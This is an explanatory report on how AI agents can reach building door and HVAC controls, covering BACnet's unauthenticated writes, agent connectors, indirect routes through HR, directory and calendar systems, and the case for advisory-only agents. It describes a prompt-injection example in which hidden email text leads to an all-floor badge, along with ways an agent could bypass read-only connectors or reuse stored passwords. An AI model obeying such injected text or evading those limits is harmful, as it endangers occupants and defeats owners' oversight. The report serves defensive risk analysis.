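# Risks of AI agents reaching door, heating and ventilation controls in buildings

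## How doors, heating and ventilation are controlled

Building control systems are the computers and devices that run a building's doors, heating, cooling and ventilation. AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task by using other software. Companies are now connecting these agents to the systems their staff use every day, some of which can unlock a door, issue a badge or change the temperature of a room. An agent set up for office work may therefore also be able to do these things.

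A building's owner can keep AI agents away from the door, heating and ventilation controls entirely, let them act within fixed limits, or start by securing the building's own network, on the view that it is already open to anyone who gets onto it. How dangerous an agent's access is, and which response makes sense, depends on how a mouse click moves a ventilation damper and how a badge unlocks a door.

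### The layers of a building system

Engineers class door, heating and ventilation controls as operational technology (OT), which monitors or controls physical equipment, unlike the information technology used for email and payroll. The usual definition, in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *operational technology*, covers "programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment" and systems that manage such devices. Its examples include building management systems, physical access control mechanisms, industrial control systems and fire control systems. The definition therefore includes a badge reader in an office lobby as well as a refinery controller. It also includes software that manages the devices controlling a fan, even if the software doesn't control the fan directly.

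A building management system (BMS) consists of the controllers and software that run a building's heating, ventilation, cooling, lighting and related equipment. A physical access control system consists of the readers, door controllers, locks and software that determine who may open which doors. Both systems have roughly the same layers.

Sensors and actuators form the lowest level of a building control system. Sensors measure conditions such as a room's temperature or whether a door is shut. Actuators move parts such as valves, dampers and bolts. Both connect to a local controller, a small computer that is often in a ceiling space or plant room. For heating and cooling, the controller repeatedly reads the sensor, compares the reading with the setpoint (the target value) and adjusts the actuator. NIST's 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security, *SP 800-82r3*, gives the example of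 a variable air volume box, a duct fitting that regulates how much air enters a room. When the temperature drifts outside the setpoints, the controller signals the box to raise or cut the airflow.

A supervisory server and one or more operator workstations sit above the local controllers. The server stores schedules and collects readings and alarms, and staff use the workstations to monitor and control the building. Any computer with the right network access and software can function as a workstation for door control, according to *UFC 4-021-02* (2025), the US Defense Department's design criteria for electronic security systems.

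The top layer consists of business software and cloud services, such as energy dashboards, room booking and the personnel records a badge office uses. It is not always clearly separate from the layer below. NIST notes that an access control server may sit in the building or in the cloud. In a later post, NIST warned that building systems' risk of attack rises significantly as they are connected to corporate networks and the cloud.

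The lower layers change much more slowly. *BACnet or "BADnet"?* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes offices, hotels and campuses with hundreds or thousands of field devices, typically in ceilings, in mechanical rooms and on rooftops, that often run for decades without being removed or rewired. A flaw in how the devices communicate can therefore outlast several generations of the office software above them.

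### How an operator changes a setpoint

These devices most often communicate using BACnet, a standard that ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, first published in 1995. BACnet's trade association puts its global market share at 77%. The OPC Foundation's *Introduction to BACnet* explains that the standard represents the parts of a building as objects with properties. A temperature reading, a fan switch or a setpoint is an object, and its properties include its name, units, alarm limits and present value. Other devices can read these properties and write to some of them.

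Suppose an operator wants a meeting room at 19°C instead of 22°C. The operator finds the room on a workstation and fills in a form. KODE Labs' *Commanding points*, the manual for a building-software platform, describes a form with fields for a priority, a value, a reason and a duration after which the command reverts. The workstation software also checks the operator's permissions. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* describes a system where people can issue commands only at the priority levels that their user privileges cover.

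The software then builds a WriteProperty request, a short message containing the object (this room's setpoint), the property (its present value), the new value (19) and a priority (8). On a BACnet/IP network, the message travels over UDP, an internet protocol that sends packets without first setting up a connection. If the room's controller is on a serial cable, as many are, a router translates the message on the way. The controller checks that the request is valid, stores 19 under priority 8 and returns an acknowledgement. If no higher-priority command is in force, its control loop now uses 19°C as the target, and the air volume box opens or closes to suit.

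Commands have priorities because several people and programs may be commanding the same object. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* gives the example of a schedule program, a facility manager and a service technician, who may all send different commands to one piece of equipment. BACnet resolves this with a list of 16 slots attached to the object, under a rule that ASHRAE (2025) quotes in an official interpretation of the standard. Each slot holds either a value or Null, meaning no command at that level. The object monitors the whole list and takes the value from the lowest-numbered slot that is not Null. A write with no stated priority goes into slot 16, which has the lowest priority. To release a command, the sender writes Null to the slot it used.

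According to Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, slots 1 and 2 are for manual and automatic life safety, 5 is for critical equipment control, 6 is for minimum on and off times, 8 is for a manual operator, and a site can use the rest as it likes. If all 16 are Null, the object uses a stored default.

Here is the meeting room with a default of 21°C. The temperatures are invented, and the slots that never change are left out.

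| Event | Slot 5 | Slot 8 | Slot 16 | Setpoint in force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No commands yet | Null | Null | Null | 21 (default) |
| Schedule writes 22 for the working day | Null | Null | 22 | 22 |
| Operator writes 19 at priority 8 | Null | 19 | 22 | 19 |
| Schedule writes 17 for the night | Null | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Operator writes Null at priority 8 | Null | Null | 17 | 17 |
| Another program writes 30 at priority 5 | 30 | Null | 17 | 30 |
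| Operator writes 19 at priority 8 | 30 | 19 | 17 | 30 |

In the fourth row, the schedule has moved to its night setting, but the room stays at 19°C because nobody has released slot 8. Entries don't expire under the rule. The duration field in KODE Labs' form deals with this, but the form belongs to the software layer above. In the last row, the operator's command is in the list but has no effect while slot 5 is filled. To regain control of the room, somebody has to clear slot 5 or write to a stronger slot.

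A slot also stores only one value. When two devices write at the same priority, the later value replaces the earlier one, as Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* explains. Releasing the slot afterwards does not restore the earlier value.

BACnet's "value" objects, which often hold setpoints, don't always have a priority list. Without one, the device ignores the priority of a command and overwrites the old number. Under ASHRAE's interpretation, if a program tries to release such a value by writing Null, the device leaves the value unchanged and reports success. The rule exists so that software doesn't have to work out in advance which objects have a list or handle pointless errors. But it means that a program can try to undo a setpoint change and receive a success message even though the changed setpoint is still in place.

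None of these mechanisms establishes who sent a command. The sender chooses the priority number, and BACnet's names for the priority slots only suggest a use, as Chipkin notes. A write at priority 5 might therefore come from a routine that protects equipment or from a laptop in the lobby. The workstation checks the operator's privileges before it creates a message, so a program that composes its own BACnet message skips that check.

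Traditional BACnet/IP does not authenticate the sender either. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described the consequences for one building management product in its advisory *Automated Logic WebCTRL Premium Server* (2026). The product inherits the protocol's lack of network-layer authentication and adds no validation of its own, so an attacker with network access could forge packets that the server or controllers might process as legitimate. The packets are also unencrypted, so an attacker can read and alter them. CISA had no reports of anyone exploiting these weaknesses.

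That advisory covers older versions of a single vendor's software, but the check is missing from the protocol itself. In *Breaking BACnet*, Krstic (2025) tested controllers from six vendors and found that they consistently accepted network input without authentication, including writes that changed live setpoints and left no audit trail. Six controllers is a small sample of a very large market, though one would expect this result from the protocol's design.

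According to Zhang and colleagues, the BACnet standard strictly requires a secure network and does not aim to protect a device from an attacker who is already on that network. Earlier research they cite showed that such an attacker can control the equipment with normal commands, without exotic malware. A newer variant, BACnet Secure Connect, adds encryption and mutual authentication, but Zhang and colleagues report, without giving a count, that most real systems lack the full secure set-up.

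### How a badge opens a door

Doors have a stronger check built in, since the whole purpose of an access control system is to establish who is asking.

When an employee holds a badge against the reader, the reader passes the badge's data to a door controller. In NIST's example, the door controller verifies the credential, and the access control server approves or refuses it. If the server approves, the control panel sends the command that unlocks the door. The controller logs the attempt, and the server eventually logs it too. The server also stores the user records and access privileges.

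A door's local controller has its own processor and memory, so it can usually keep handling badges for a while when its connection to the central server is down. In *UFC 4-021-02*, the Defense Department counts this as a major benefit of the design. The local copy of the permissions can be large. CEM Systems, a manufacturer, advertises a two-door controller that stores up to 250,000 cardholders and 50,000 offline transactions and makes access decisions at the door whether or not the server is reachable.

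A local copy can also be out of date. The Defense Department noted in *UFC 4-021-02NF*, a superseded edition of its criteria, that if the link fails, new users may be unable to get in and people who have lost their authorization can still enter.

Software can therefore open a door in two ways. It can send an unlock command, or it can change the records that the controllers copy so that an ordinary badge opens the door whenever its holder arrives. In the second case, the door log shows only a valid badge. Disconnecting the server does not reverse the change, because the controllers keep using the last copy they received. An emergency response that starts by disconnecting the network could preserve the permission that somebody wanted to revoke.

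The software stores entry rules as well as names. Anti-passback, a rule against lending badges, lets the system refuse entry to anyone who didn't badge out last time. A two-person rule stops a cardholder from entering an empty secure area alone. Both are software settings, so changing them can keep authorized people out or let someone in alone. The Defense Department requires that people can leave freely at all times, whatever the exit procedure, so these settings are not supposed to keep anyone in.

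In a power cut, a fail-safe lock unlocks because it needs power to stay locked, while a fail-secure lock stays locked because it needs power to unlock. Both terms usually describe the outside of the door, according to iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022), a guide to door hardware and building codes. People inside can leave through most doors in either case, because the inside handle works mechanically. Fail-secure locks are much more common where the lock doesn't affect exit. An exterior door with a fail-safe lock can be opened from the street whenever the power fails.

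The exceptions are locks that do affect people's exit. An electromagnetic lock holds the door shut with a powered magnet. Model building codes typically require such a lock to release on a fire alarm, a power failure or both, so it has to be fail-safe. Delayed-exit locks and the controlled-exit locks in some health care facilities must also be fail-safe. Magnetic locks are popular because they are easy to fit to an existing door, but the Defense Department calls them the designer's last choice. A power cut leaves an unstaffed site unsecured. A motion sensor normally releases the magnet for people on their way out, so someone walking past it inside can also unlock the door for a stranger who is listening for the click.

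"Fail-safe" and "fail-secure" describe only what a lock does when it loses power, though they are easy to misread as guarantees about software. A fail-secure lock opens when a system energizes it, whether the command came from a valid badge or a mistaken program, and a fail-safe lock stays locked for as long as the power stays on. Some industrial plants, typically refineries and chemical works, also have a separate safety-instrumented system that brings equipment to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit, but such systems are not typical of offices.

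### AI agents and their tools

Building software has long acted on its own by following schedules, for example by writing 22 to slot 16 at six in the morning. AI agents are a different kind of program. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and eight other agencies, defines them broadly as software that processes data, makes decisions and initiates autonomous actions using AI models. This section uses a narrower definition that fits office software, in which agents are language models that carry out a task by choosing and using software tools over many steps. An employee might ask one to get ready for a client's visit at three o'clock. The agent looks up the calendar, books a room, orders a visitor badge and checks whether the room is too warm, with each step depending on what the last one returned.

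Nobody writes that sequence down beforehand, and it may differ the next time. CISA and its partners note that engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input does not always produce the same output. The agencies also say that such models typically run in the business layer, possibly on data exported from the control network. The AI that runs closer to the equipment is mostly an older, predictive kind, used for jobs like spotting a failing machine.

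A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as "read temperature" or "unlock door". The model produces the tool's name and the values to go with it, such as a room number and 19°C. Ordinary software then carries out the call, so the model never handles a BACnet packet. A tool that changes a setpoint has much the same form as one that changes a calendar entry, with a name, a short description and some blanks for the model to fill in.

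The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to data sources and tools. A supplier of building software can offer tools such as "read temperature" and "change setpoint" through an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools and passes on calls to them. A customer's agent can then use these tools without anyone writing custom code to connect it to the building software.

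Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an AI model reads, so that the model follows them. In the earlier example of the client's visit, the client's email could give an arrival time and, in white type at the bottom, an instruction to issue the visitor a badge for every floor. The agent reads the email to find the time, and orders the badge. If the agent's account has permission to issue badges, the access control server receives a valid request from an authorized user, the door controllers copy the new record, and the badge works on every floor without any equipment malfunctioning.

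## How an office agent comes to reach a building's controls

Indirect reach is the ability to change a building system by changing another system that acts on it. For example, an agent with no tool for ordering visitor badges may still be able to unlock a door by editing a record that the door system acts on. Anyone reading the agent's list of tools would notice a badge tool, but indirect reach is easy to miss because every tool involved looks like office work.

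Vendors describe most of these routes in their manuals and product pages. That is good evidence that a connection exists and roughly how it works, but it doesn't show how many buildings use it. A few routes have no such documentation, and the argument for them is based on how companies commonly connect their systems.

### Connectors for heating and ventilation equipment

The shortest route is a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that sends BACnet messages. PyPI's *BACnet MCP Server*, the download page for the open-source project bacnet-mcp, lists a tool for reading a property of a BACnet object and another for writing one. The sample configuration names two devices, "Boiler" and "Valve", and one sample request sets a value to 42. The developer published version 0.4.0 in September 2026.

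To use the write tool, an agent needs a connection to this server, and the server needs a network path to the equipment. The agent doesn't need an account on the building management system (BMS), because traditional BACnet doesn't authenticate senders. The server can require its own login, but the installer has to set that up. By default, the server accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so an agent on that computer can still connect.

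The write tool has fields for the device, object, property and value, but none for the priority. Unless the underlying software sets one, the value goes into slot 16, which has the lowest priority. An operator's command in slot 8 would then override the agent, and the next scheduled write would replace the agent's value. A setpoint without a priority list has no such protection. Every field also has a default, so if the model left them all out, the call would write 1.0 to the first analog value on the default device. If that object were a room's setpoint in Celsius, the target would become 1°C, unless the controller enforces its own limits.

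Other BACnet connectors restrict writing. *rusty-bacnet-mcp*, by the pseudonymous developer jscott3201 (2026), offers much the same pair of tools but ships in read-only mode. The write tools return an error until the operator changes a setting or starts the program with a special option. The entry for *brick-bacnet-mcp* in Glama's directory of MCP servers describes a connector with no write tool. An agent can use it to list devices and their objects, read values and retrieve a labelled map of the equipment. Its developer left out writing to keep the compliance burden small. The connector also has no authentication and assumes a trusted local network.

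These projects are small. The server that is read-only by default had two stars on GitHub, a rough measure of user interest, when a directory recorded it in May 2026. The projects show that connecting an agent to BACnet takes little work, and that the connector's author decides whether write access is on by default. The large manufacturers, including Honeywell with its Forge platform, are instead building agents into their own products, according to brick-bacnet-mcp's developer.

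A read-only connector limits only what an agent can do through that connector. Many coding agents can also run programs on the computer they work from. If that computer can reach the controllers, the agent could write a short program that sends BACnet messages without using the connector. No vendor documents this as a feature, but the way BACnet accepts commands makes it possible.

Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling home devices, has a broader connector. The program also works with KNX, a control standard that many commercial buildings use. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes two built-in sets of tools. The "Device control" set covers only the devices the owner has made available to voice assistants. The "Home Assistant" set can read everything and perform any action, but requires an administrator account.

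In a new installation, the main connection offers an agent both sets of tools, plus any that later add-ons bring, and the read-only option is off. An agent signed in as an administrator can therefore operate everything, even if the owner has made only the lamps available to voice assistants, which the owner may not expect. If somebody adds KNX equipment six months later, the agent gets the KNX tools without anyone changing its settings. The owner can prevent this by giving the agent the separate address that offers only device control. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, also asks the user before it calls one of these tools, unless the user has chosen to always allow it.

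### Connectors for doors

Zapier, a service that passes actions between business applications, offers agents a ready-made connection to door systems made by Kisi. This is the plainest case of direct access to a door, because the tools are named for what they do. Zapier's *Kisi MCP* lists tools including "Unlock Lock", "Create Unlock Schedule", "Create Access Link" and one that deletes a person's access rights. The agent needs a connected Kisi account, and the user chooses which actions to enable.

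PyPI's *UniFi Access MCP Server* describes an open-source connector with 34 tools for another door system. An agent can use them to lock and unlock doors, create and revoke cards and PINs, and edit the policies that determine who may enter. An API key, a password for programs, is enough to read most data, but most changes need a local administrator's username and password. The connector previews each change and carries it out only after confirmation. How much protection this gives depends on whether a person or the model that requested the change confirms it.

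Brivo (2026) announced in May that its programming interface for doors and cameras was ready for AI agents. The announcement matters more than a hobby project because Brivo has more than two million devices at over 100,000 sites. Brivo mainly described documentation formatted for AI models, which an agent can use to write a program that works with the interface. It did not describe a ready-made "unlock door" tool like the one for Kisi.

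Brivo's older article *Enabling Smarter Access Control with the Brivo RESTful API* describes an interface that can do everything from listing events to opening a door. An agent that has the documentation and a customer's credentials can write a program that opens that customer's doors. Collin Trimble, who runs a security installation firm in Houston, used an agent named OpenClaw to connect Brivo's door system to another company's intrusion detector. He described the result he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote the integration. A mistake in such a program can persist after the agent's session ends, because the program can keep running.

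Brivo also sells an agent that operates doors itself. Josh Dempsey, a sales executive at the security company Interface Systems, describes it in SecurityInfoWatch's *When Access Control Gets a Brain*. Since April 2026, a school administrator has been able to lock down every door by saying "lock down the building" into a phone.

Siemens' MCP server for Building X, its cloud platform for buildings, provides only documentation. Siemens' *Working with AI and APIs* describes a set-up in which a programmer's AI model gets one function that lists the available documentation and another that fetches it, neither of which connects to a building. In the sample task, the model writes a Python program that signs in with credentials the programmer supplies, finds a device and displays its last ten readings. The same method could produce a program that changes values wherever the Siemens interface permits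 it, but somebody would have to supply the credentials and run the program. A company that counts "building MCP servers" without checking what each one can do would group this one with bacnet-mcp, which can write to a boiler.

### The onboarding agent and the server room

Suppose a company uses an agent to prepare records for new employees. The agent can edit staff records in Workday, a widely used personnel system, but has no tools for doors, badges or user accounts. Ines is joining as a support coordinator. Her manager emails the agent that she will be working with the infrastructure team and asks it to update her record. The agent changes her job title to "Infrastructure Coordinator", a reasonable reading of the email.

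The company also has a years-old rule that anyone whose job title starts with "Infrastructure" belongs to an infrastructure staff group. The security manager has given that group access to the server room.

1. The agent calls a tool named "Change Job". In the version that Zapier's *Workday Integrations* lists, the call must include the worker, a date and a reason, and it can also set the job title, location and pay. Zapier labels it as a tool that writes data.

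2. The new title reaches Microsoft Entra ID, the directory in which the company keeps its user accounts. Microsoft offers a service that checks Workday on a schedule and automatically updates a person's account when the name, title or manager changes.

3. Entra ID applies the group rule. When an attribute such as a job title changes, according to Microsoft, the directory checks all its rules for automatic groups and adds or removes the person accordingly. Ines joins the infrastructure group.

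4. The group's new membership reaches the door system. Verkada's *Microsoft Entra ID* explains how the company's software receives users and groups from the directory through SCIM, a standard for copying such records between systems. Updates follow automatically as the directory changes.

5. The door system lets Ines in. Verkada's *Use SCIM for Access Groups* describes how an administrator turns a directory group into a door access group and assigns it access levels, which determine the doors it opens. The security manager did this long ago, so nobody has to do anything now. When Ines next holds her badge to the server room reader, the door unlocks.

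The agent has done its job correctly, nobody has attacked it, and every system has worked as designed. The door log shows an authorized person's valid badge.

Workday's approval process may interrupt the chain at the first step, the change of job title. Sim's *Workday*, a guide to another agent connection, warns that a job change may need the company's approval, and that a receipt for the request doesn't prove the change went through. Redpanda's *Workday Managed MCP Server* likewise describes such changes as multi-step processes driven by approvals. A careful manager might stop the change, but the form needn't mention a door. Zapier's list also includes a tool named "Approve Task". An agent with this tool and the one for requesting job changes might be able to approve its own request if the company's Workday settings let the same account request and approve a change.

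The change is also awkward to undo. An administrator who notices Ines in the infrastructure group can't remove her directly, because Entra ID doesn't allow manual changes to the membership of an automatic group. Somebody has to correct the title or rewrite the rule, then wait for the correction to pass through the same chain.

Microsoft warns about the third step because, if such a group controls access to something sensitive, anyone who can edit the attributes its rule uses can in effect decide who gets in. It recommends checking who can edit each attribute, both in Entra ID and in any system that supplies it. Microsoft forbids automatic membership for groups that can hold administrator roles in its own directory. A group whose members can open a server room has no such protection unless the company using the directory also decides to assign its members by hand.

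Vendors document all five links, but each covers only its own product, and none describes the whole chain. The job-title rule and the server room are invented. The evidence suggests that a company can build this chain from standard parts, and perhaps already has without noticing, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Dempsey describes a version that runs in the other direction and is already in use at the best-equipped sites, where recording someone's dismissal in Workday deactivates their badge everywhere within seconds. This is a sensible security measure, but a mistaken dismissal record also locks an employee out.

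Agents can already change records at both ends of the office part of this chain. ServiceNow's *Use HCM AI agents for HR Service Delivery Advanced Integration with Workday* (2026) describes agents that employees use to request time off or update their own details in Workday. Okta (2025), which supplies identity software, released a server that lets agents create users and change group memberships, and gives "Add this new employee to the engineering group" as a sample request. Okta says in its list of use cases that a hosted version, now in early access, does the same within the permissions that the company grants. Verkada accepts groups from Okta as well as from Microsoft, so an agent with Okta's group tool would start at the fourth step and skip any approval in Workday.

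Verkada also offers a shorter path. A company can choose to store a badge's number and status ("active" or "deactivated") in spare fields of the Microsoft directory, and the door system copies them from there. An agent with permission to edit those fields could activate a badge without changing any groups.

### Bookings and payments

Calendars are a simpler route because there are fewer systems between the agent and the door. Kisi lets a customer link a Google calendar to a door, which then stays unlocked during every event on that calendar. Kisi warns that this includes events created by anyone with edit access, so an agent that schedules meetings needs only that access to unlock the door. Zapier's *Microsoft Outlook + ProdataKey* offers a similar automation for another door system, unlocking a door or gate when an Outlook event starts.

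A calendar that controls a door should be separate from the one people use for meetings, and the first step in Kisi's instructions is to create one. But an assistant with access to all of an employee's calendars will see the door calendar listed with the others, perhaps as "Front entrance", and adding a delivery to it would seem sensible. Attackers can also put instructions for an agent in calendar invitations, as researchers showed with Google's Gemini.

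Bookings can control heating and ventilation in much the same way. Siemens' *Connect Automation* describes an event-booking product that schedules heating, ventilation, lighting and door access for approved events, through BACnet/IP or Niagara, a common platform for building controls. Follett Software's *Schedule your HVAC and Door Access Systems* describes a similar product for school districts, which should work wherever the equipment's control points are visible and writable over BACnet/IP. An agent that can book the gym for Saturday can therefore turn on its heating that day, and if it cancels a booking by mistake, it may leave a full room without ventilation. With the Siemens product, a person must also approve the event, unless the agent has the authority to approve it.

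Payment records can also control doors. Brivo lists a recent integration with a gym chain that grants or revokes entry based on whether a member has paid. A billing agent that corrects an invoice there could give or remove a member's access to the gym, an effect that few people reviewing the agent would think to check for.

### Work orders, passwords and screens

An agent can also affect a building's heating or doors by asking a person to make the change. Facilities teams commonly work from a queue of requests, and an agent that handles office complaints might file one to raise the temperature on the fourth floor or leave a loading door open for a contractor, which takes only permission to create requests. A technician can refuse or phone to ask why, so this route is less dependable than a synced database. But a technician with thirty similar-looking requests may carry out a plausible one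 without checking where it came from. This route is inferred from ordinary practice, and no vendor's documentation confirms it.

Stored passwords can give an agent access that nobody meant to give it. According to its documentation, the guided setup for the UniFi Access connector writes the door controller's login details into a local settings file. If the user has already connected other UniFi products on the same controller, such as cameras, the setup reuses those login details. This suggests that another agent working on the same computer, perhaps one that only fixes code, could open the file and use the password to log in to the door controller directly, skipping the connector's preview and confirmation. Zapier keeps its customers' credentials away from the model, and warns that scripts often hold keys in shared code folders where they can leak.

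Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. If such an agent works on a machine where somebody is logged in to the building management system, it can fill in the same setpoint form as the operator, using the operator's permissions. An ordinary office computer can serve as a workstation for the system, so the machine needn't be in a control room. This route is also an inference from what screen-operating agents do and how building software works.

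An agent working through the operator's screen could issue a stronger command than one using bacnet-mcp. A change made through the operator's form would typically enter slot 8 and override the schedule. The audit log would show the operator's name.

### Drawing reach as a graph

A company can find these routes by drawing a graph. Each point is something that can change, such as a job title, a calendar or a lock. An arrow from one point to another means that changing the first changes the second. These are the arrows for an imaginary office with several of the links described above.

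| A change here | causes a change there | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job title in the staff record | Job title in the directory | Documented by Microsoft |
| Job title in the directory | Infrastructure group | Documented by Microsoft |
| Infrastructure group | Server room access | Documented by Verkada |
| Event on the entrance calendar | Front door unlocked | Documented by Kisi |
| Approved booking of the hall | Ventilation in the hall | Documented by Siemens |
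| Request to the facilities team | Any setpoint or door a technician controls | Inferred |
| Click on a logged-in BMS workstation | Any setpoint the operator controls | Inferred |

An agent's reach can be traced in rounds, starting from everything its tools can change directly. Each round adds whatever the points already found can affect, until a round adds nothing new. For example, an office agent might have three tools, "edit staff record", "create calendar event" and "file facilities request". The first round adds the directory's job title, the front door, and the setpoints and doors under a technician's control. The second adds the infrastructure group, and the third adds the server room. The list of tools includes no doors or setpoints because it covers only what the agent can change directly.

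A list of permissions can mislead in the same way. Kisi asks for read-only access to the Google calendar, so an administrator reviewing that request would see nothing alarming. But Kisi controls the door according to what it reads there, so the permission that matters is permission to edit the calendar.

An agent can extend its reach without changing anything if it can read a file that contains a password. Each password it can read gives it a new starting point, which is everything that the password's account can change. A tool named "read file" may therefore extend an agent's reach further than one named "edit staff record".

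The graph shows what could happen, but some steps happen only under certain conditions. For example, only some job titles put a person in the infrastructure group, and an approver may reject the change. It helps to write these conditions on the arrows, along with any delay and whether a person has to act. The graph will also be incomplete, since nobody documents every old script or every technician's habits. An agent may therefore be able to reach a door even if the graph shows no path to it.

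A diagram of what an agent can reach goes out of date even when nobody changes the agent. If the security manager gives the infrastructure group access to a second door, the onboarding agent can reach that door too, although its tools and permissions haven't changed. Agents that write integrations also create new connections themselves, as OpenClaw did when it connected a door system to an intrusion detector.

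It is probably easier to work backwards from the doors and machines that could do serious harm, because an office has relatively few of them but thousands of fields in its business software. For the server room, the company would ask which access groups open it, what determines membership of those groups, and who or what can edit that information. Three or four such questions produce a short list of fields and accounts, which the company can compare with what its agents can write. In Ines's case, the list would include the job title.

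## The case for keeping agents out of the control path

A company that has traced how its agents can reach doors and ventilation could cut every route that lets them send commands. The agents would still read temperatures, alarms and energy use, and could recommend changes, but only a person or the building's ordinary automation would make them. The main advantage is that nobody has to predict how an agent will behave. If an agent misreads a request, or follows an instruction that an attacker hid in an email, the immediate result is a bad recommendation. A company can check in an afternoon what an account has permission to change, but it can't check how a model will respond to every email it might receive.

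Suppose a building's server copies its readings every few minutes to a database outside the control network, including the list of commands behind each setpoint. An agent searches the database, finds a meeting room that an operator set to 19°C last Tuesday and never released, and recommends releasing the command. The facilities manager, who might know that the room is full of equipment this week, decides whether to accept the recommendation. If she does, she releases the command using her own login. The agent needs no account on the building management system and no network path to the controllers. If a planted instruction made it recommend 30°C for the server room, a person would still have to enter the change.

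The argument is stronger for doors than for heating, because a door unlocked by mistake can let in someone who is still inside after it is locked again. An overheated room cools down once somebody corrects the setpoint, and people usually notice the heat before it does any harm.

### What the security agencies recommend

The main official support for this position is the guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) that nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published on December 3, 2025. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can produce plausible but false information that an operator might act on. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

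"Safety" in that sentence means physical safety. Cooling an office by two degrees is hardly a safety decision, but turning off the ventilation in a laboratory that handles solvents is one, and so is unlocking a ward for patients with dementia. An agent could use the same tool for harmless and dangerous actions, just by entering a different room number. This is a reason to withhold the tool unless something other than the model restricts which rooms the agent can control.

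The agencies are less strict about other decisions. They want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because AI may respond too slowly. They also warn that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. But they don't rule it out, and where AI does update control logic, they recommend safety thresholds and separate sensor readings that bring a person in. A rule that agents may only read data and give advice is therefore stricter than the agencies' guidance, which could also be cited to support letting agents act within limits.

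The nine agencies prefer to push data out of the control network, so that the AI system never has standing access to it. A one-way gateway, which physically blocks return traffic, can enforce this. In one of their examples, a maintenance system has read-only access to exported data and recommends when to take equipment out of service. The US National Security Agency, one of the nine, recommended in its announcement pushing data to a separate AI system "where appropriate" (NSA, 2025).

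The exported data needs protection too. CISA and its partners describe network diagrams and operating sequences as highly valuable to attackers, and note that measurements can reveal what an organization is doing. In an office, ventilation readings may show which floors are empty at night. An agent with read-only access can still leak this data, so the company should export only what the agent's task needs.

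The agencies also want any process that uses AI to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation, and they want operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before that happens. Reverting is easy when the agent only gives advice, because the schedules and local controllers are already running the building when somebody switches the agent off. If an agent has been setting temperatures for two years, the fallback works only if somebody has kept the old schedules up to date.

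Manual operation may be a weak fallback. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents thought their organizations could run everything by hand for more than two days (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). That figure comes from a report on critical infrastructure, and an office can probably tolerate a few badly heated days better than a water plant can tolerate incorrect chemical dosing. But the office may also have nobody on site who knows how to run its heating and ventilation by hand.

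The December guidance is voluntary, and the agencies wrote it for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. OT includes building and door controls, so a power company could apply the guidance to its own headquarters, but a law firm with the same controllers is not among the intended readers. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reported that in October 2026 a coalition of security experts was still calling for binding rules even for US government buildings. The coalition wanted baseline security standards for OT owned by federal agencies, which rely on more than 8,000 buildings with ventilation, door and other systems.

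Six of the nine agencies wrote for a wider readership, including industry in general, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. They also suggest defining separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In a building, the agent that reads tenants' emails would then be unable to change anything. Until standards mature, they want organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). But they also recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages, under human oversight, which suggests that they see tight restrictions as a starting point.

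### What the research on heating and ventilation shows

The research gives little support for putting language models in charge of equipment. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies published from 2023 to March 2026. They rated 63 as research-only, three as near-term and none as ready for industry to adopt. Only four reached pilot level, meaning a short trial in a real building, and two of those described the same office. No paper reported sustained routine use. Of the 15 papers mainly about control, 12 tested their systems only in simulation.

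The review also sorts the studies by who is responsible for the final action, using four levels.

| Level | What the language model does | What a person does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory | Recommends an action | Decides and acts | Suggests releasing an old setpoint command |
| Generates for review | Produces code, a report or a set of values | Reviews it before use | Drafts new control settings |
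| Autonomous, low risk | Issues commands that take effect immediately | Gives no prior approval | Changes a comfort setpoint |
| Autonomous, high risk | Issues commands with direct safety implications | Gives no prior approval | Controls emergency ventilation |

Four studies used the autonomous low-risk level, all in comfort or advisory settings, and none used the autonomous high-risk level. A company should assign the levels room by room, because a setpoint that affects only comfort in an office could damage equipment in a server room. The review doesn't cover doors, so the case for excluding agents from door control depends on the official guidance and on how hard it is to undo an intrusion.

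The review's ratings don't show that advice works and control fails, since the field evidence for both is thin. The review rated no systems "ready", but its definition of that term requires a record of sustained use under human oversight and no autonomous authority over safety-critical actions. A high-risk autonomous system could not have earned that rating however well it performed. Many of the 63 research-only studies were also about advice, or about building energy models for an engineer to check.

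The errors found in the studies are better evidence for keeping a person between the agent and the controls. In one study, training GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to diagnose faults in air-handling equipment raised its accuracy on a standard test from 29.5% to nearly 100%. But Neubauer and colleagues note that the model could give the right diagnosis for the wrong reason, and that it needed separate training for other kinds of equipment. In another study, a group of agents produced different energy-saving recommendations from one run to the next. An engineer who sees conflicting recommendations can investigate, whereas an automatic system would carry out whichever one came up.

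Neubauer and colleagues think several supervised uses deserve trials now, including cleaning up inconsistent sensor names, answering questions from equipment manuals and explaining what a conventional controller is doing. All of these fit a policy that limits agents to reading and advising.

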